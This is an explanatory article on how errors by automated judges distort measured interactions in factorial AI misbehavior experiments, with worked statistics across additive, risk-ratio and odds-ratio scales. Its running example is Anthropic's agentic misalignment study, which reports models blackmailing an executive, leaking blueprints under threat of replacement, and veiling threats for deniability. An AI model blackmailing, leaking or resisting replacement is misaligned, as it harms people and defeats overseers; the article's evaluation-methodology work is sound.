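# How errors by automated judges distort measured interactions in misbehavior rates

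## Factorial misbehavior experiments scored by a judge

A factorial experiment varies two or more factors and records the outcome under every combination of their settings. The smallest version, the two-by-two, has four conditions because each of its two factors is either present or absent. Researchers choose this design over testing one factor at a time because it reveals interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

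In AI safety, researchers use factorial experiments to find out what leads a language model to blackmail someone or leak secrets. They run the model many times in each condition and compare the share of runs that show the behavior. Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is slow, so a judge usually labels them. The judge is a classifier or a second language model that marks each transcript as misbehavior or not. Its mistakes shift the measured rates. Because an interaction compares four rates, mistakes that look tolerable in any one of them can shrink an interaction, hide it, or create one where none exists.

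### The agentic misalignment experiment of 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment of this kind in 2025. It gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without human approval. In one scenario, the emails reveal that an executive named Kyle is having an affair, which gives the model material for blackmail. In another, a competitor asks for confidential defense blueprints, which the model can leak. Anthropic wrote the prompts to rule out harmless options, partly so that all misbehavior would fall into one category that is easy to track. For instance, colleagues have already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind.

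The first factor was a threat of replacement. In conditions with the threat, the emails said that the company would decommission the model later that day; in conditions without it, they said explicitly that the model would not be replaced. The second factor was a conflict of goals. In conditions with the conflict, the system prompt usually told the model to serve American interests, while the emails showed the company turning toward a "global perspective". In conditions without it, the model received no goal and the emails suggested no difference in priorities. A control condition had neither factor.

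The wording of the threat depends on whether there is also a goal conflict. The replacement model has the opposite goals when there is a conflict, and is a plain upgrade with the same priorities when there isn't. Adding the second factor therefore changes more than one sentence of the material given to the model being tested, and this also changes the transcripts the judge scores.

Each rate rests on 100 samples. To label them, Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 3.7 to classify the transcripts and combined its answers with some hard-coded string matching. For Claude Opus 4, the main text of the post gives three of the four rates for each behavior:

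| Condition | Blackmail | Corporate espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Threat alone | 86% | – |
| Goal conflict alone | – | 57% |
| Both | 96% | 96% |

Three rates are enough to support Anthropic's conclusion that either factor can be sufficient to trigger misbehavior, but measuring an interaction requires all four. If the missing blackmail rate, with goal conflict alone, is *x*%, then the threat raises blackmail by 86 percentage points without a goal conflict and by 96 − *x* with one. The second effect minus the first is 10 − *x*, so the factors reinforce each other if *x* is below 10 and partly substitute for each other if it is above 10.

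These rates are out of date. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, with no blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer version of that post, add two caveats: Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and the zero for Opus 4.5 holds only for the current set of evaluations. Some evidence also suggests that recognizing the test affects the blackmail rate. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up to the 2025 study, mention an experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being under evaluation raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

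Results outside Anthropic are mixed. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, reports no harmful action in 48 runs of the blackmail and espionage scenarios and calls for harder, less public ones. But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) still found harmful behavior on the agentic misalignment evaluation in versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. When all four rates are zero, there is no interaction to measure, so studying how such factors combine in current Claude models requires new scenarios and a judge that can recognize whatever new misbehavior they elicit.

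### What a judge can get wrong

The true rate, *p*, is the share of transcripts in a condition that show misbehavior, and the observed rate, *q*, is the share that the judge flags. The two differ because a judge can miss misbehavior or flag a transcript that contains none.

The 2025 study includes transcripts that could lead a judge to make either error. In a demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle that he had personal considerations deserving careful thought. In its reasoning, the model described the message as hinting at the affair without an explicit threat, to keep plausible deniability. A judge that requires an explicit threat would produce a false negative here. In another run, the same model posed as an automated security system and emailed Kyle's wife about the affair. Anthropic treats this as sabotage but not blackmail, since the model demanded nothing of Kyle, so a judge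 that flags it as blackmail produces a false positive.

Two probabilities describe how often these errors occur. Sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that the judge flags a transcript that does show misbehavior. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the probability that it flags a transcript that shows none (medical papers usually report one minus this number, under the name specificity). Youden's index is the difference between them:

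$$J = s - f$$

*J* equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags clean and misbehaving transcripts equally often, whose labels therefore carry no information. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate has *J* = 0.85. The observed rate, *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), counts flags on both misbehaving and clean transcripts, so its error depends on the true rate, *p*.

Both *s* and *f* depend on the judge and on the transcripts it scores. If they are the same in all four conditions, the error is constant, which statisticians call non-differential misclassification. If either differs between conditions, the error is condition-dependent, or differential. This could happen if models under threat of replacement wrote more veiled messages than models with only a goal conflict, so that the judge missed more of them.

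Anthropic's control condition provides a partial check on false positives. Across all the models and both scenarios, the only misbehavior recorded in that condition was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. A judge with a 5% false-positive rate would leave 100 clean transcripts all unflagged only about six times in a thousand (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006), so the 2025 classifier probably raised very few false alarms on control transcripts. But these transcripts are easier to classify because the model has no reason to write about leverage or survival. In the other conditions, a model may weigh blackmail at length before deciding against it, and the control results don't measure how often the classifier flagged such transcripts by mistake.

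### Interaction on three scales

Whether two factors interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Let $p_{00}$ be the true misbehavior rate with neither factor, $p_{10}$ the rate with only the first, $p_{01}$ the rate with only the second and $p_{11}$ the rate with both. The effect of the first factor can be a difference in percentage points, a ratio of rates (risk ratio) or a ratio of odds, where the odds for a rate $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. On each scale, the interaction compares the first factor's effect with and without the second factor.

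In percentage points, one effect minus the other gives

$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

which is zero when there is no interaction. Epidemiologists, who face the same question with two causes of one disease, call it the interaction contrast; Kalilani and Atashili (2006), in *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, take it as the basic measure on the additive scale. With risk ratios, one effect divided by the other gives

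$$\frac{p_{11}/p_{01}}{p_{10}/p_{00}} = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}$$

which is 1 when there is no interaction. The odds-ratio version has the same form, with odds in place of rates.

In an invented example, the true misbehavior rates are 10% with neither factor, 20% with either factor alone, and 50% with both. Without the second factor, the first raises the rate by 10 points, which is a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.25. With the second factor, the first raises the rate by 30 points, which is a risk ratio of 2.5 and an odds ratio of 4. The interaction is then 30 − 10 = 20 points, or 2.5/2 = 1.25 as a ratio of risk ratios, or 4/2.25 ≈ 1.78 as a ratio of odds ratios. The factors reinforce each other on all three scales.

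If the last invented rate is 40% instead of 50% and the others stay the same, the first factor doubles the rate whether or not the second is present, so there is no interaction on the risk-ratio scale. There is still an interaction in percentage points, because the first factor adds 10 points in one case and 20 in the other. Judge error does not cause this difference between the scales, since these are the true rates, as a perfect judge would report them.

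| Scale | Value for no interaction | Rates 10, 20, 20, 50% | Rates 10, 20, 20, 40% | Joint rate that would mean no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0 | +20 | +10 | 30% |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 40% |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1.78 | 1.19 | 36% |

The last column keeps the first three rates at 10, 20 and 20% and asks what the fourth would have to be. The gap between its first two entries is no accident of the numbers. The joint rate that means "no interaction" in risk ratios exceeds the one that means "no interaction" in percentage points by

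$$\frac{(p_{10}-p_{00})(p_{01}-p_{00})}{p_{00}}$$

which is zero only if one of the factors does nothing on its own. So if each factor has an effect by itself, an absence of interaction on one of these two scales guarantees an interaction on the other. A claim that two factors "interact" is incomplete until it names the scale.

Odds ratios need particular care here because misbehavior is common in many of these experiments. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when an outcome is rare, but the two diverge as the outcome becomes more common. Adding the goal conflict to the threat raised Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 86 to 96%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is only 1.12, but the odds ratio is 3.9. Kalilani and Atashili simulated what happens when analysts put odds ratios into a formula for additive interaction that is meant for risk ratios. One of their cases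 amounts to rates of 30, 60, 60 and 90%, which have no interaction in percentage points. The formula correctly gives 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0 with risk ratios, but gives 21 − 3.5 − 3.5 + 1 = 15 with odds ratios.

The same authors note an argument in epidemiology that the additive scale better reflects how causes work together. The scale is also practical for misbehavior, because a difference in percentage points converts directly into a number of extra incidents. The difference can also be calculated when the control rate is zero, as in Anthropic's finding, while both ratios would require dividing by zero.

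### Error bars that leave the judge out

Published rates usually come with error bars, but these don't cover everything that might be wrong with a rate, as the frequency estimates in the summer 2026 follow-up show. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model, with an automated auditor playing out the simulated deployment. A GPT-5.5 judge then read each transcript and assigned it to an outcome category. The error bars are Wilson 95% confidence intervals, a standard interval for a proportion. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested. In a fraud scenario, the judge classified 13 of GPT-5.5's 20 runs as tampering with company records, which gives an interval of roughly 43 to 82%.

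Lynch and colleagues explain that such an interval shows how much the rate could move in another 20 runs, not measurement error in the judge. The distinction matters because the same post describes Claude judges that knowingly returned wrong labels. For one behavior, coaching a human employee to disclose confidential information, they had no reliable automated judge. They counted only the runs in which the model itself sent such information outside the company, which is easier to score but a different behavior.

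More runs narrow the interval but don't reduce the judge's error. Suppose the model never misbehaves in some condition and the judge has the 5% false-positive rate from before (both numbers are invented). One flag in 20 runs gives an interval of about 1 to 24%. With 500 flags in 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 4.6 to 5.4%, so the estimate is very precise but still excludes the true rate of zero.

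Estimates of an interaction have so much sampling error that researchers tend to focus on it alone. For the invented rates of 10, 20, 20 and 50%, with 100 runs per condition and a perfect judge, the 20-point interaction has a 95% margin of about 16 points either way. With 20 runs per condition, the margin is about 36 points. Collecting more runs narrows the margin but does not correct a faulty judge's errors.

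Researchers often compare their judge with human labels, but many report only a single percentage of agreement. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, human annotators reviewed 1,584 runs and agreed with the judge on 88 to 91% of them, depending on the label. This check was large and careful, but percentage agreement combines missed misbehavior with false positives, and it depends on how common misbehavior is. The judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would agree with perfect human labels on 94.5% of transcripts if the true rate of misbehavior were 10%, but on 92.5% if it were 50%. At the 10% rate, a judge that never flagged anything would still agree on 90%.

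It helps if a paper at least reports whether its judge flags more or less often than humans do. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which measures false claims in emails between AI trading agents, reports 92% agreement on only 50 emails, all labeled by one author. It also reports that all three judges it tried flag less often than the human labeler. This suggests that the judges' main error is missing false claims, and so that their sensitivity is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below or whether sensitivity is the same for every kind of email.

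## Constant judge error and interactions in percentage points

If a judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in every condition, the measured interaction in percentage points is, on average, the true interaction multiplied by Youden's index, *J*. As long as *J* is positive, constant error can't create an interaction where there is none or reverse the direction of a real one.

### From true rates to observed rates

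The observed rate adds the judge's correct flags, *sp*, to its false positives, *f*(1 − *p*). Grouping the terms that contain *p* gives

$$q = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)p = f + Jp$$

The observed rate therefore increases linearly with the true rate. It equals *f* if the model never misbehaves, rises by *J* points for every one-point increase in the true rate, and reaches *s* if the model always misbehaves. With the example judge (90% sensitivity, 5% false-positive rate), the expected observed rate always lies between 5% and 90%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call this formula the classical misclassification relationship.

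Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts (1%) show misbehavior. On average, the example judge flags 9 of those 10, but it also flags 49.5 of the 990 clean ones. The observed rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flags are wrong. If 950 of the 1,000 transcripts show misbehavior, the judge flags an average of 855 of them and 2.5 of the 50 clean ones, so the observed rate is 85.75% when the true rate is 95%.

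Somewhere between these two cases is a rate that the judge gets right on average, because its false positives exactly replace the misbehavior it misses. Setting *q* equal to *p* gives

$$p^* = \frac{f}{1-J} = \frac{f}{f+1-s}$$

Subtracting $p^* = f + Jp^*$ from $q = f + Jp$ shows what happens to every other rate:

$$q - p^* = J(p - p^*)$$

Judge error moves each measured rate toward *p*\*, leaving it at a fraction *J* of its original distance. For the example judge, *p*\* is 0.05/0.15, or 33%, so true rates below 33% come out too high and true rates above it come out too low. Rates move toward 50% only if the judge misses misbehavior as often as it flags clean transcripts, so that *f* equals 1 − *s*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formula with a judge that has 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate. Its crossover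 point is 75%, so it overstates true rates below 75%.

A judge that rarely raises false alarms has a crossover point near zero. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) puts its judge's false-positive rate at no more than 1.5% and finds that the judge misses a substantially larger share of the answers it should flag. The paper therefore treats all its reported rates as approximate lower bounds. This is reasonable for common behavior but less safe for rare behavior. If the judge's sensitivity were 80% (an invented figure), a 1.5% false-positive rate would put the crossover point at 7%, and the judge would overstate any true rate below that.

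### From rates to differences and interactions

Pulling all the rates toward the same point also brings them closer together. If the true rates in two conditions are $p_1$ and $p_0$, the difference between the observed rates is

$$q_1 - q_0 = (f + Jp_1) - (f + Jp_0) = J(p_1 - p_0)$$

The false-positive rate raises the observed rate in both conditions by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference. Epidemiologists have known this for decades. In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson gave the formula for comparing disease rates in two populations and credited it to a 1956 paper. They found it reassuring that if both kinds of error are below 50%, the population with more disease also has the higher observed rate. As they noted, that condition is stricter than necessary, since the direction of the difference is preserved whenever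 *s* is larger than *f*. A judge with 30% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate misses most misbehavior, but its *J* is 0.29, so on average it still ranks two conditions correctly.

Gullen and colleagues also considered studies in which some people are recorded in the wrong group, for example a smoker as a nonsmoker. In their example, a 10% error rate in recording the disease reduces a difference to 80% of its true size. If the groups are equally large and are also recorded with a 10% error rate, only 64% of the difference remains. Experiments on AI models avoid this further loss because the researchers set the factors and know which condition produced each transcript.

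*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language-model judges, describing the judge as a "linear filter" that scales a true difference between two models by *J*. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) likewise concludes that a judge with equal accuracy on the old and new versions of a product only rescales the measured effect of the change.

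An interaction is one difference minus another, so the argument extends to four conditions. Substituting *q* = *f* + *Jp* for each observed rate gives

$$q_{11} - q_{10} - q_{01} + q_{00} = (f - f - f + f) + J(p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00})$$

The four false-positive terms cancel, which leaves *J* times the true interaction. For the invented rates of 10, 20, 20 and 50%, the example judge gives these results on average:

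| Condition | True rate | Observed rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 13.5% | +3.5 |
| First factor only | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| Second factor only | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| Both factors | 50% | 47.5% | −2.5 |
| Interaction | 20 points | 17 points | −3 |

All four measured rates are wrong, three of them too high and one too low. Without the second factor, the first factor's measured effect is 8.5 points instead of 10. With the second factor, it is 25.5 points instead of 30. Both effects shrink to 85% of their true size, so the interaction, which is the difference between them, shrinks by the same proportion, from 20 points to 17.

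If the true joint rate were 30% instead of 50%, there would be no interaction in percentage points. The judge would observe a joint rate of 30.5%, and the observed interaction would also be zero (30.5 − 22 − 22 + 13.5 = 0). The observed rates would still be wrong, but their errors are the same linear function of the true rates, so they cancel in the contrast. Under constant judge error, a real interaction can disappear only if *J* is zero, and it can change sign only if *J* is negative, meaning that the judge flags clean transcripts more often than misbehaving ones.

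A researcher who knows *J* can divide the observed interaction by it to recover the true size. Without knowing *J*, the researcher can still treat 17 points as a conservative figure, provided that the error is constant and the sampling error is small. The cancellation works because the interaction is calculated only by adding and subtracting rates. Constant error can distort an interaction in risk ratios or odds ratios in more complicated ways, and *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) warns that even unbiased misclassification tends to distort how much a measure of association varies between groups.

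### The loss of power

A smaller interaction is harder to detect. Bross (1954), in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables*, asked how classification errors affect conclusions from the usual significance tests, which assume that every label is correct. One of his examples resembles the use of an automated judge. Researchers running a large mental health survey can rarely give everyone a psychiatric diagnosis, so they might use a subsample of known cases to build a scale from a questionnaire, then classify everyone by a cutoff on that scale. This procedure can make appreciable errors in both directions.

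Lawrence and Taylor, writing about exposure measures in epidemiology, summarize Bross's finding that equal errors in both groups reduce the test's power, its chance of detecting a real association, but do not change its size, the probability of a false alarm when no association exists. In the literature on language-model judges, Lee and colleagues cite Bross on the problem with reporting raw judge scores, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) cites him among the classical sources for its question of whether a judge's error preserves, inflates or reverses a particular contrast.

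Bross studied tables with two groups, but the same loss occurs with an interaction. The usual test divides the estimated interaction by its standard error and calls the result *z*. An interaction is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With *n* transcripts in each condition, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{q_{00}(1-q_{00}) + q_{10}(1-q_{10}) + q_{01}(1-q_{01}) + q_{11}(1-q_{11})}{n}}$$

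With the invented rates, 100 transcripts per condition and a perfect judge, the standard error is 8.12 points and the expected *z* is 20/8.12, or about 2.46. For the example judge, the standard error is 8.42 points and the expected *z* is 17/8.42, or about 2.02. The probability of a significant result falls from about 69% to about 52%.

To restore the original *z*, the researcher needs about 49% more transcripts, or 149 per condition instead of 100. Most of the increase comes from the interaction shrinking to 85% of its original size. The required number of transcripts is inversely proportional to the square of the interaction, so the shrinkage multiplies that number by 1/0.85², or about 1.38. The judge also moves the three low rates closer to 50%, where sampling variance is highest, and this raises the total variance by about 7%. The two factors multiply to roughly 1.49.

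Calculating the true rates from known error rates does not avoid the need for larger samples, although Gullen and colleagues suggested it could, because it does not recover the information lost to the judge's errors. Dividing by *J* turns the 17 points back into 20, but it also raises the standard error from 8.42 to 9.91 points, so *z* is still 2.02.

Statistical power falls quickly as judges get worse. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues warn in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology* that low sensitivity and specificity can have a "catastrophic" effect on the power to detect a change in a rate. The table below applies five judges to the invented rates. The weak judge is invented, but judges A and B have the error rates of two judges that Collot and colleagues compared on 1,000 labeled responses, 8.3% of which contained safety violations.

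| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | *J* | Observed interaction | Chance of significance with 100 transcripts per condition | Transcripts per condition to match 100 from a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 20 points | 69% | 100 |
| Example judge | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 17 points | 52% | 149 |
| Judge A | 76% | 15% | 0.61 | 12.2 points | 27% | 330 |
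| Judge B | 57% | 8% | 0.49 | 9.8 points | 24% | 394 |
| Weak judge | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 8 points | 14% | 782 |

Judge B agreed with the correct labels on 90% of the responses and judge A on only 85%. A researcher who chose by accuracy would pick B and would need about 19% more transcripts to study this interaction than with A. Collot and colleagues use the comparison to argue for choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as *J*. They tested this in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three candidate judges and five models to rank by how often they misbehave. Choosing by balanced accuracy yielded the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

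But *J* determines only how much an interaction shrinks. Power also depends on noise, and when misbehavior is rare, most of the noise comes from false positives. If the invented rates were 1, 2, 2 and 5%, judge B would need about 6% fewer transcripts than judge A, because its lower false-positive rate would slightly outweigh its lower *J*. Between judges with similar values of *J*, the one with fewer false positives is better for studying rare behavior.

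### More transcripts and chance errors

Extra transcripts compensate for lost power, but the estimate still averages 3 points below the true value of 20. With 100 transcripts per condition, the example judge gives a typical 95% interval of about 0.5 to 33.5 points, which is so wide that the bias hardly matters. With 10,000 per condition, the typical interval runs from 15.3 to 18.7 points and excludes the true value.

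Adding transcripts doesn't reduce the 3-point bias, because the same judge labels them with the same error rates. At about 3,000 transcripts per condition, the bias is as large as the margin of error, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true interaction only about half the time. At 10,000, it contains it only about 5% of the time. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes the same point about regressions that use AI-generated labels as an explanatory variable: the standard error shrinks, but the bias from wrong labels remains.

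In small experiments, chance can easily outweigh the bias. Even when the judge's error rates are constant, the number of mistakes it makes varies. Among 10 misbehaving transcripts, a judge with 90% sensitivity misses one on average, but it misses none about 35% of the time and three or more about 7% of the time. The model's behavior also varies from run to run, so even with a perfect judge, the interaction measured in any one experiment could be above or below 20 points.

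In *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) criticize researchers who assume that constant error must have made their own estimate too small. Constant error shrinks the estimate on average over many repetitions of a study, but a single study's estimate can be above or below the true value. They simulated studies that followed 5,000 exposed and 5,000 unexposed people and recorded exposure with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The true risk ratio was 1.5, and the risk without exposure was 1%. The average estimate was 1.28, so the errors did weaken the association on average. But 19% of the simulated studies overestimated the true ratio, and 9% gave a ratio below 1, which is in the wrong direction.

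Their simulation covers errors in recording the exposure, whereas a judge misrecords the outcome, but chance has the same effect in both cases. With the example judge and 100 transcripts per condition, the observed interaction exceeds the true 20 points in roughly a third of experiments and has the wrong sign in about 2%. With 20 transcripts per condition, the number of runs per scenario in Anthropic's summer 2026 follow-up, it has the wrong sign in about one in six experiments.

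Selective reporting makes it even less safe to assume that a published interaction is an underestimate. With 100 transcripts per condition, an interaction has to reach about 16.5 points to be significant. Judge errors shrink the average estimate across all experiments to 17 points, but if researchers publish only the significant results, the published estimates average about 23 points, which is more than the true interaction.

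## Constant judge error and interactions in ratios or odds

A judge with the same error rates in every condition can create an interaction in risk ratios or odds ratios, hide a real one, or reverse its direction. It can't create an interaction in percentage points. As late as 2014, Jiang and VanderWeele wrote in *Additive Interaction in the Presence of a Mismeasured Outcome* that little was known about how interaction measures perform when the outcome is misclassified. Earlier work had covered errors in recording the exposures, or misclassified outcomes with only one exposure.

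### False positives and risk ratios

Suppose the true rates are 1% with neither factor, 5% with either factor alone and 25% with both. The first factor multiplies the rate by five whether or not the second is present, so there is no interaction in risk ratios. The example judge, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, flags on average 5.85% of transcripts with neither factor, 9.25% with either alone and 26.25% with both. The first factor's observed risk ratio is therefore 9.25/5.85 = 1.58 without the second factor and 26.25/9.25 = 2.84 with it. The second ratio divided by the first is 1.79, so the judge's errors have created a sizable interaction.

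False positives add about five percentage points to each of the low rates. That makes a rate of 1% almost six times as large but less than doubles a rate of 5%. The first risk ratio has the 1% rate as its denominator, so it shrinks far more than the second.

The same thing happens with other rates. There is no interaction in risk ratios when $p_{11}p_{00} = p_{10}p_{01}$. Substituting *q* = *f* + *Jp* into the matching products of observed rates gives

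$$q_{11}q_{00} - q_{10}q_{01} = J^2(p_{11}p_{00} - p_{10}p_{01}) + fJ(p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00})$$

If the true risk ratios don't interact, the first term is zero. The second term contains the interaction in percentage points, which can't be zero if each factor has an effect of its own. So if each factor has an effect, any judge with false positives and a positive *J* creates an interaction in risk ratios where none exists. If both factors raise misbehavior, the error makes them appear to reinforce each other.

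The second term can also outweigh a real interaction of the opposite sign. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) gives lung cancer risks from a study of smoking and asbestos: 0.11% with neither, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The ratio of risk ratios is 0.78, so the two exposures together multiply the risk by less than the product of their separate effects. A diagnostic test with the example judge's error rates would turn 0.78 into 1.39, making the combined effect appear larger than that product.

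An observed interaction in risk ratios can overstate the true one. For the invented rates of 10, 20, 20 and 50%, the example judge's errors shrink the interaction in percentage points but raise the ratio of risk ratios from 1.25 to 1.32.

If the true control rate is zero, the true risk ratio is undefined, but false positives make the observed control rate positive, so the observed ratio looks usable. If a factor raises the true misbehavior rate from 0 to 86%, the example judge yields a risk ratio of about 16. A judge with the same sensitivity but a 1% false-positive rate would yield about 78 for the same change.

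### Opposite odds-ratio interactions from the same judge

With odds ratios, the direction of the false interaction depends on how common misbehavior is. The next example again uses invented rates, for one model that rarely misbehaves and one that often does. In both, each factor multiplies the odds of misbehavior by six, regardless of the other factor, so neither has an interaction in odds ratios.

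| Model | Neither factor | Either factor alone | Both factors | First factor's odds ratio, second absent | First factor's odds ratio, second present | Interaction odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare misbehavior, true | 2.0% | 10.9% | 42.4% | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Rare misbehavior, observed | 6.7% | 14.3% | 41.0% | 2.32 | 4.17 | 1.80 |
| Common misbehavior, true | 30% | 72% | 93.9% | 6 | 6 | 1 |
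| Common misbehavior, observed | 30.5% | 66.2% | 84.8% | 4.46 | 2.85 | 0.64 |

A researcher who treated the observed odds ratios as the true ones would conclude that the factors amplify each other in the first model and partly substitute for each other in the second. They might then look for a difference in training to explain the contrast, although both models respond to the factors in exactly the same way.

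Larger experiments make the false finding more likely. With 100 transcripts per condition, the usual test on the log odds scale gives a significant interaction in about 16% of experiments on either model, instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 per condition, it does so in more than 85%. These results are consistent with Bross's finding that equal errors in both groups don't change a test's false-alarm rate. Bross considered the hypothesis that two groups have the same rate, and if the true rates are equal, constant error leaves the observed rates equal too. But two factors can have no odds-ratio interaction while the rates in all conditions differ, and constant error can then create an interaction in the observed rates.

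### Local shrinkage of a log-odds effect

The two false interactions arise because the judge shrinks the same true effect by different amounts at different rates. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the odds, since multiplying the odds by six then means adding the same amount, 1.79, wherever the rate starts. A small change in the log odds of *p* changes *p* itself by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. The judge passes on a fraction *J* of that change to *q*, and converting back to log odds divides by *q*(1 − *q*). Multiplying the three steps gives the fraction of a small log-odds effect that survives:

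$$\frac{J\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

For the example judge, this local shrinkage factor takes the following values:

| True rate | Observed rate | Share of a small log-odds effect that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 9.25% | 0.48 |
| 20% | 22% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 85.75% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 89.15% | 0.09 |

In the middle of the range, the observed rate is close to the true one, so the factor is close to *J*. At the ends, the factor falls toward zero because the observed rate can't go below 5% or above 90%. The observed odds therefore stay between about 0.05 and 9, even as the true odds fall toward zero or rise without limit.

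If the true rate is 1%, doubling the true odds adds only about one misbehaving transcript per hundred to a count that already includes five false positives, so the observed odds rise by 15%. The same doubling raises the observed odds by 78% if the true rate starts at 50%, and by 20% if it starts at 95%.

A large effect is a series of small ones, so how much it shrinks depends on the rates it passes through. In the model that rarely misbehaves, the first factor alone moves the true rate from 2 to 10.9%, and the measured log-odds effect is only 47% of the true one. When the second factor is present, the first moves the rate from 10.9 to 42.4%, and the measured effect is 80% of the true one. In the model that often misbehaves, the effect shrinks less when the first factor acts alone. The measured effect is then 83% of the true one, as the rate moves from 30 to 72%, compared with only 59% when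 the second factor is present and the rate moves from 72 to 93.9%.

Simulations in cancer research show the same pattern with much lower false-positive rates. Hill, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of outcome misclassification in risk effect modeling in cancer population studies*, simulated groups of 50,000 people in which a risk factor had a true log odds ratio of 1. With perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of only 0.5%, the average estimate was 22.9% too low when 1.95% of people had cancer, but only 6.9% too low when 7.5% did. If those two populations were the two settings of a second factor, an analyst would find an interaction odds ratio of about 1.17, even though the true value is 1, meaning no interaction. With a 2% false-positive rate, the interaction odds ratio would be about 1.36.

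### Hidden and reversed interactions

Unequal shrinkage can also cancel a real interaction. If the invented rates are still 2.0% with neither factor and 10.9% with either alone, but the rate with both is 26.9% instead of 42.4%, the first factor multiplies the odds by six without the second factor and by three with it. The true interaction odds ratio is therefore 0.5. The example judge flags 6.7% of transcripts with neither factor, 14.3% with either alone and 27.8% with both. The observed odds ratio for the first factor is 2.32 with or without the second, so the measured odds show no interaction.

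The interaction disappears because the judge's errors shrink the larger effect more. The first factor's sixfold effect occurs at low rates, where false positives obscure much of it, while its threefold effect occurs at higher rates, where they obscure less. More transcripts would only make the researcher more confident that there is no interaction.

For any joint rate between 26.9 and 42.4%, the observed interaction has the wrong direction. At 35%, for example, the true interaction odds ratio is 0.73 and the observed one is 1.38. The same four conditions have a positive interaction in percentage points, and judge error shrinks it from about 15 points to 13 without changing its sign.

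Judge error can hide a very large interaction when a true rate is near 100%. If the true rates are 30% with neither factor, 72% with either one alone and 99.7% with both, the interaction odds ratio is above 20, but the observed value is almost exactly 1. The true odds at a rate of 99.7% are about 21 times the odds at 94%, but the observed odds differ much less because the judge misses a tenth of the misbehavior in either case.

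### Judges without false positives

Interactions in risk ratios survive intact if the judge never flags a clean transcript. With *f* = 0, the observed rate is *q* = *sp*, so the sensitivity cancels:

$$\frac{q_{11}\,q_{00}}{q_{10}\,q_{01}} = \frac{(s\,p_{11})(s\,p_{00})}{(s\,p_{10})(s\,p_{01})} = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}$$

Each separate risk ratio is unchanged for the same reason. Martin's *Example of Misclassification Bias*, written for medical researchers, considers an outcome measure with perfect specificity and 70% sensitivity. A true risk ratio of 2.0 remains 2.0, because the measure misses the same proportion of cases in both groups. Martin recommends taking this into account when choosing a cutoff on a continuous scale. A researcher whose judge gives each transcript a score could likewise set a high threshold for flagging, though the judge would then miss more misbehavior,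 which makes the estimates noisier.

A false-positive rate that is merely low may not be enough, since what matters is its size relative to the lowest true rate. For the invented rates of 1, 5, 5 and 25%, a judge with 90% sensitivity produces these ratios of risk ratios, all of which should be 1:

| False-positive rate | Observed ratio of risk ratios |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 1.07 |
| 0.5% | 1.29 |
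| 1% | 1.48 |
| 5% | 1.79 |

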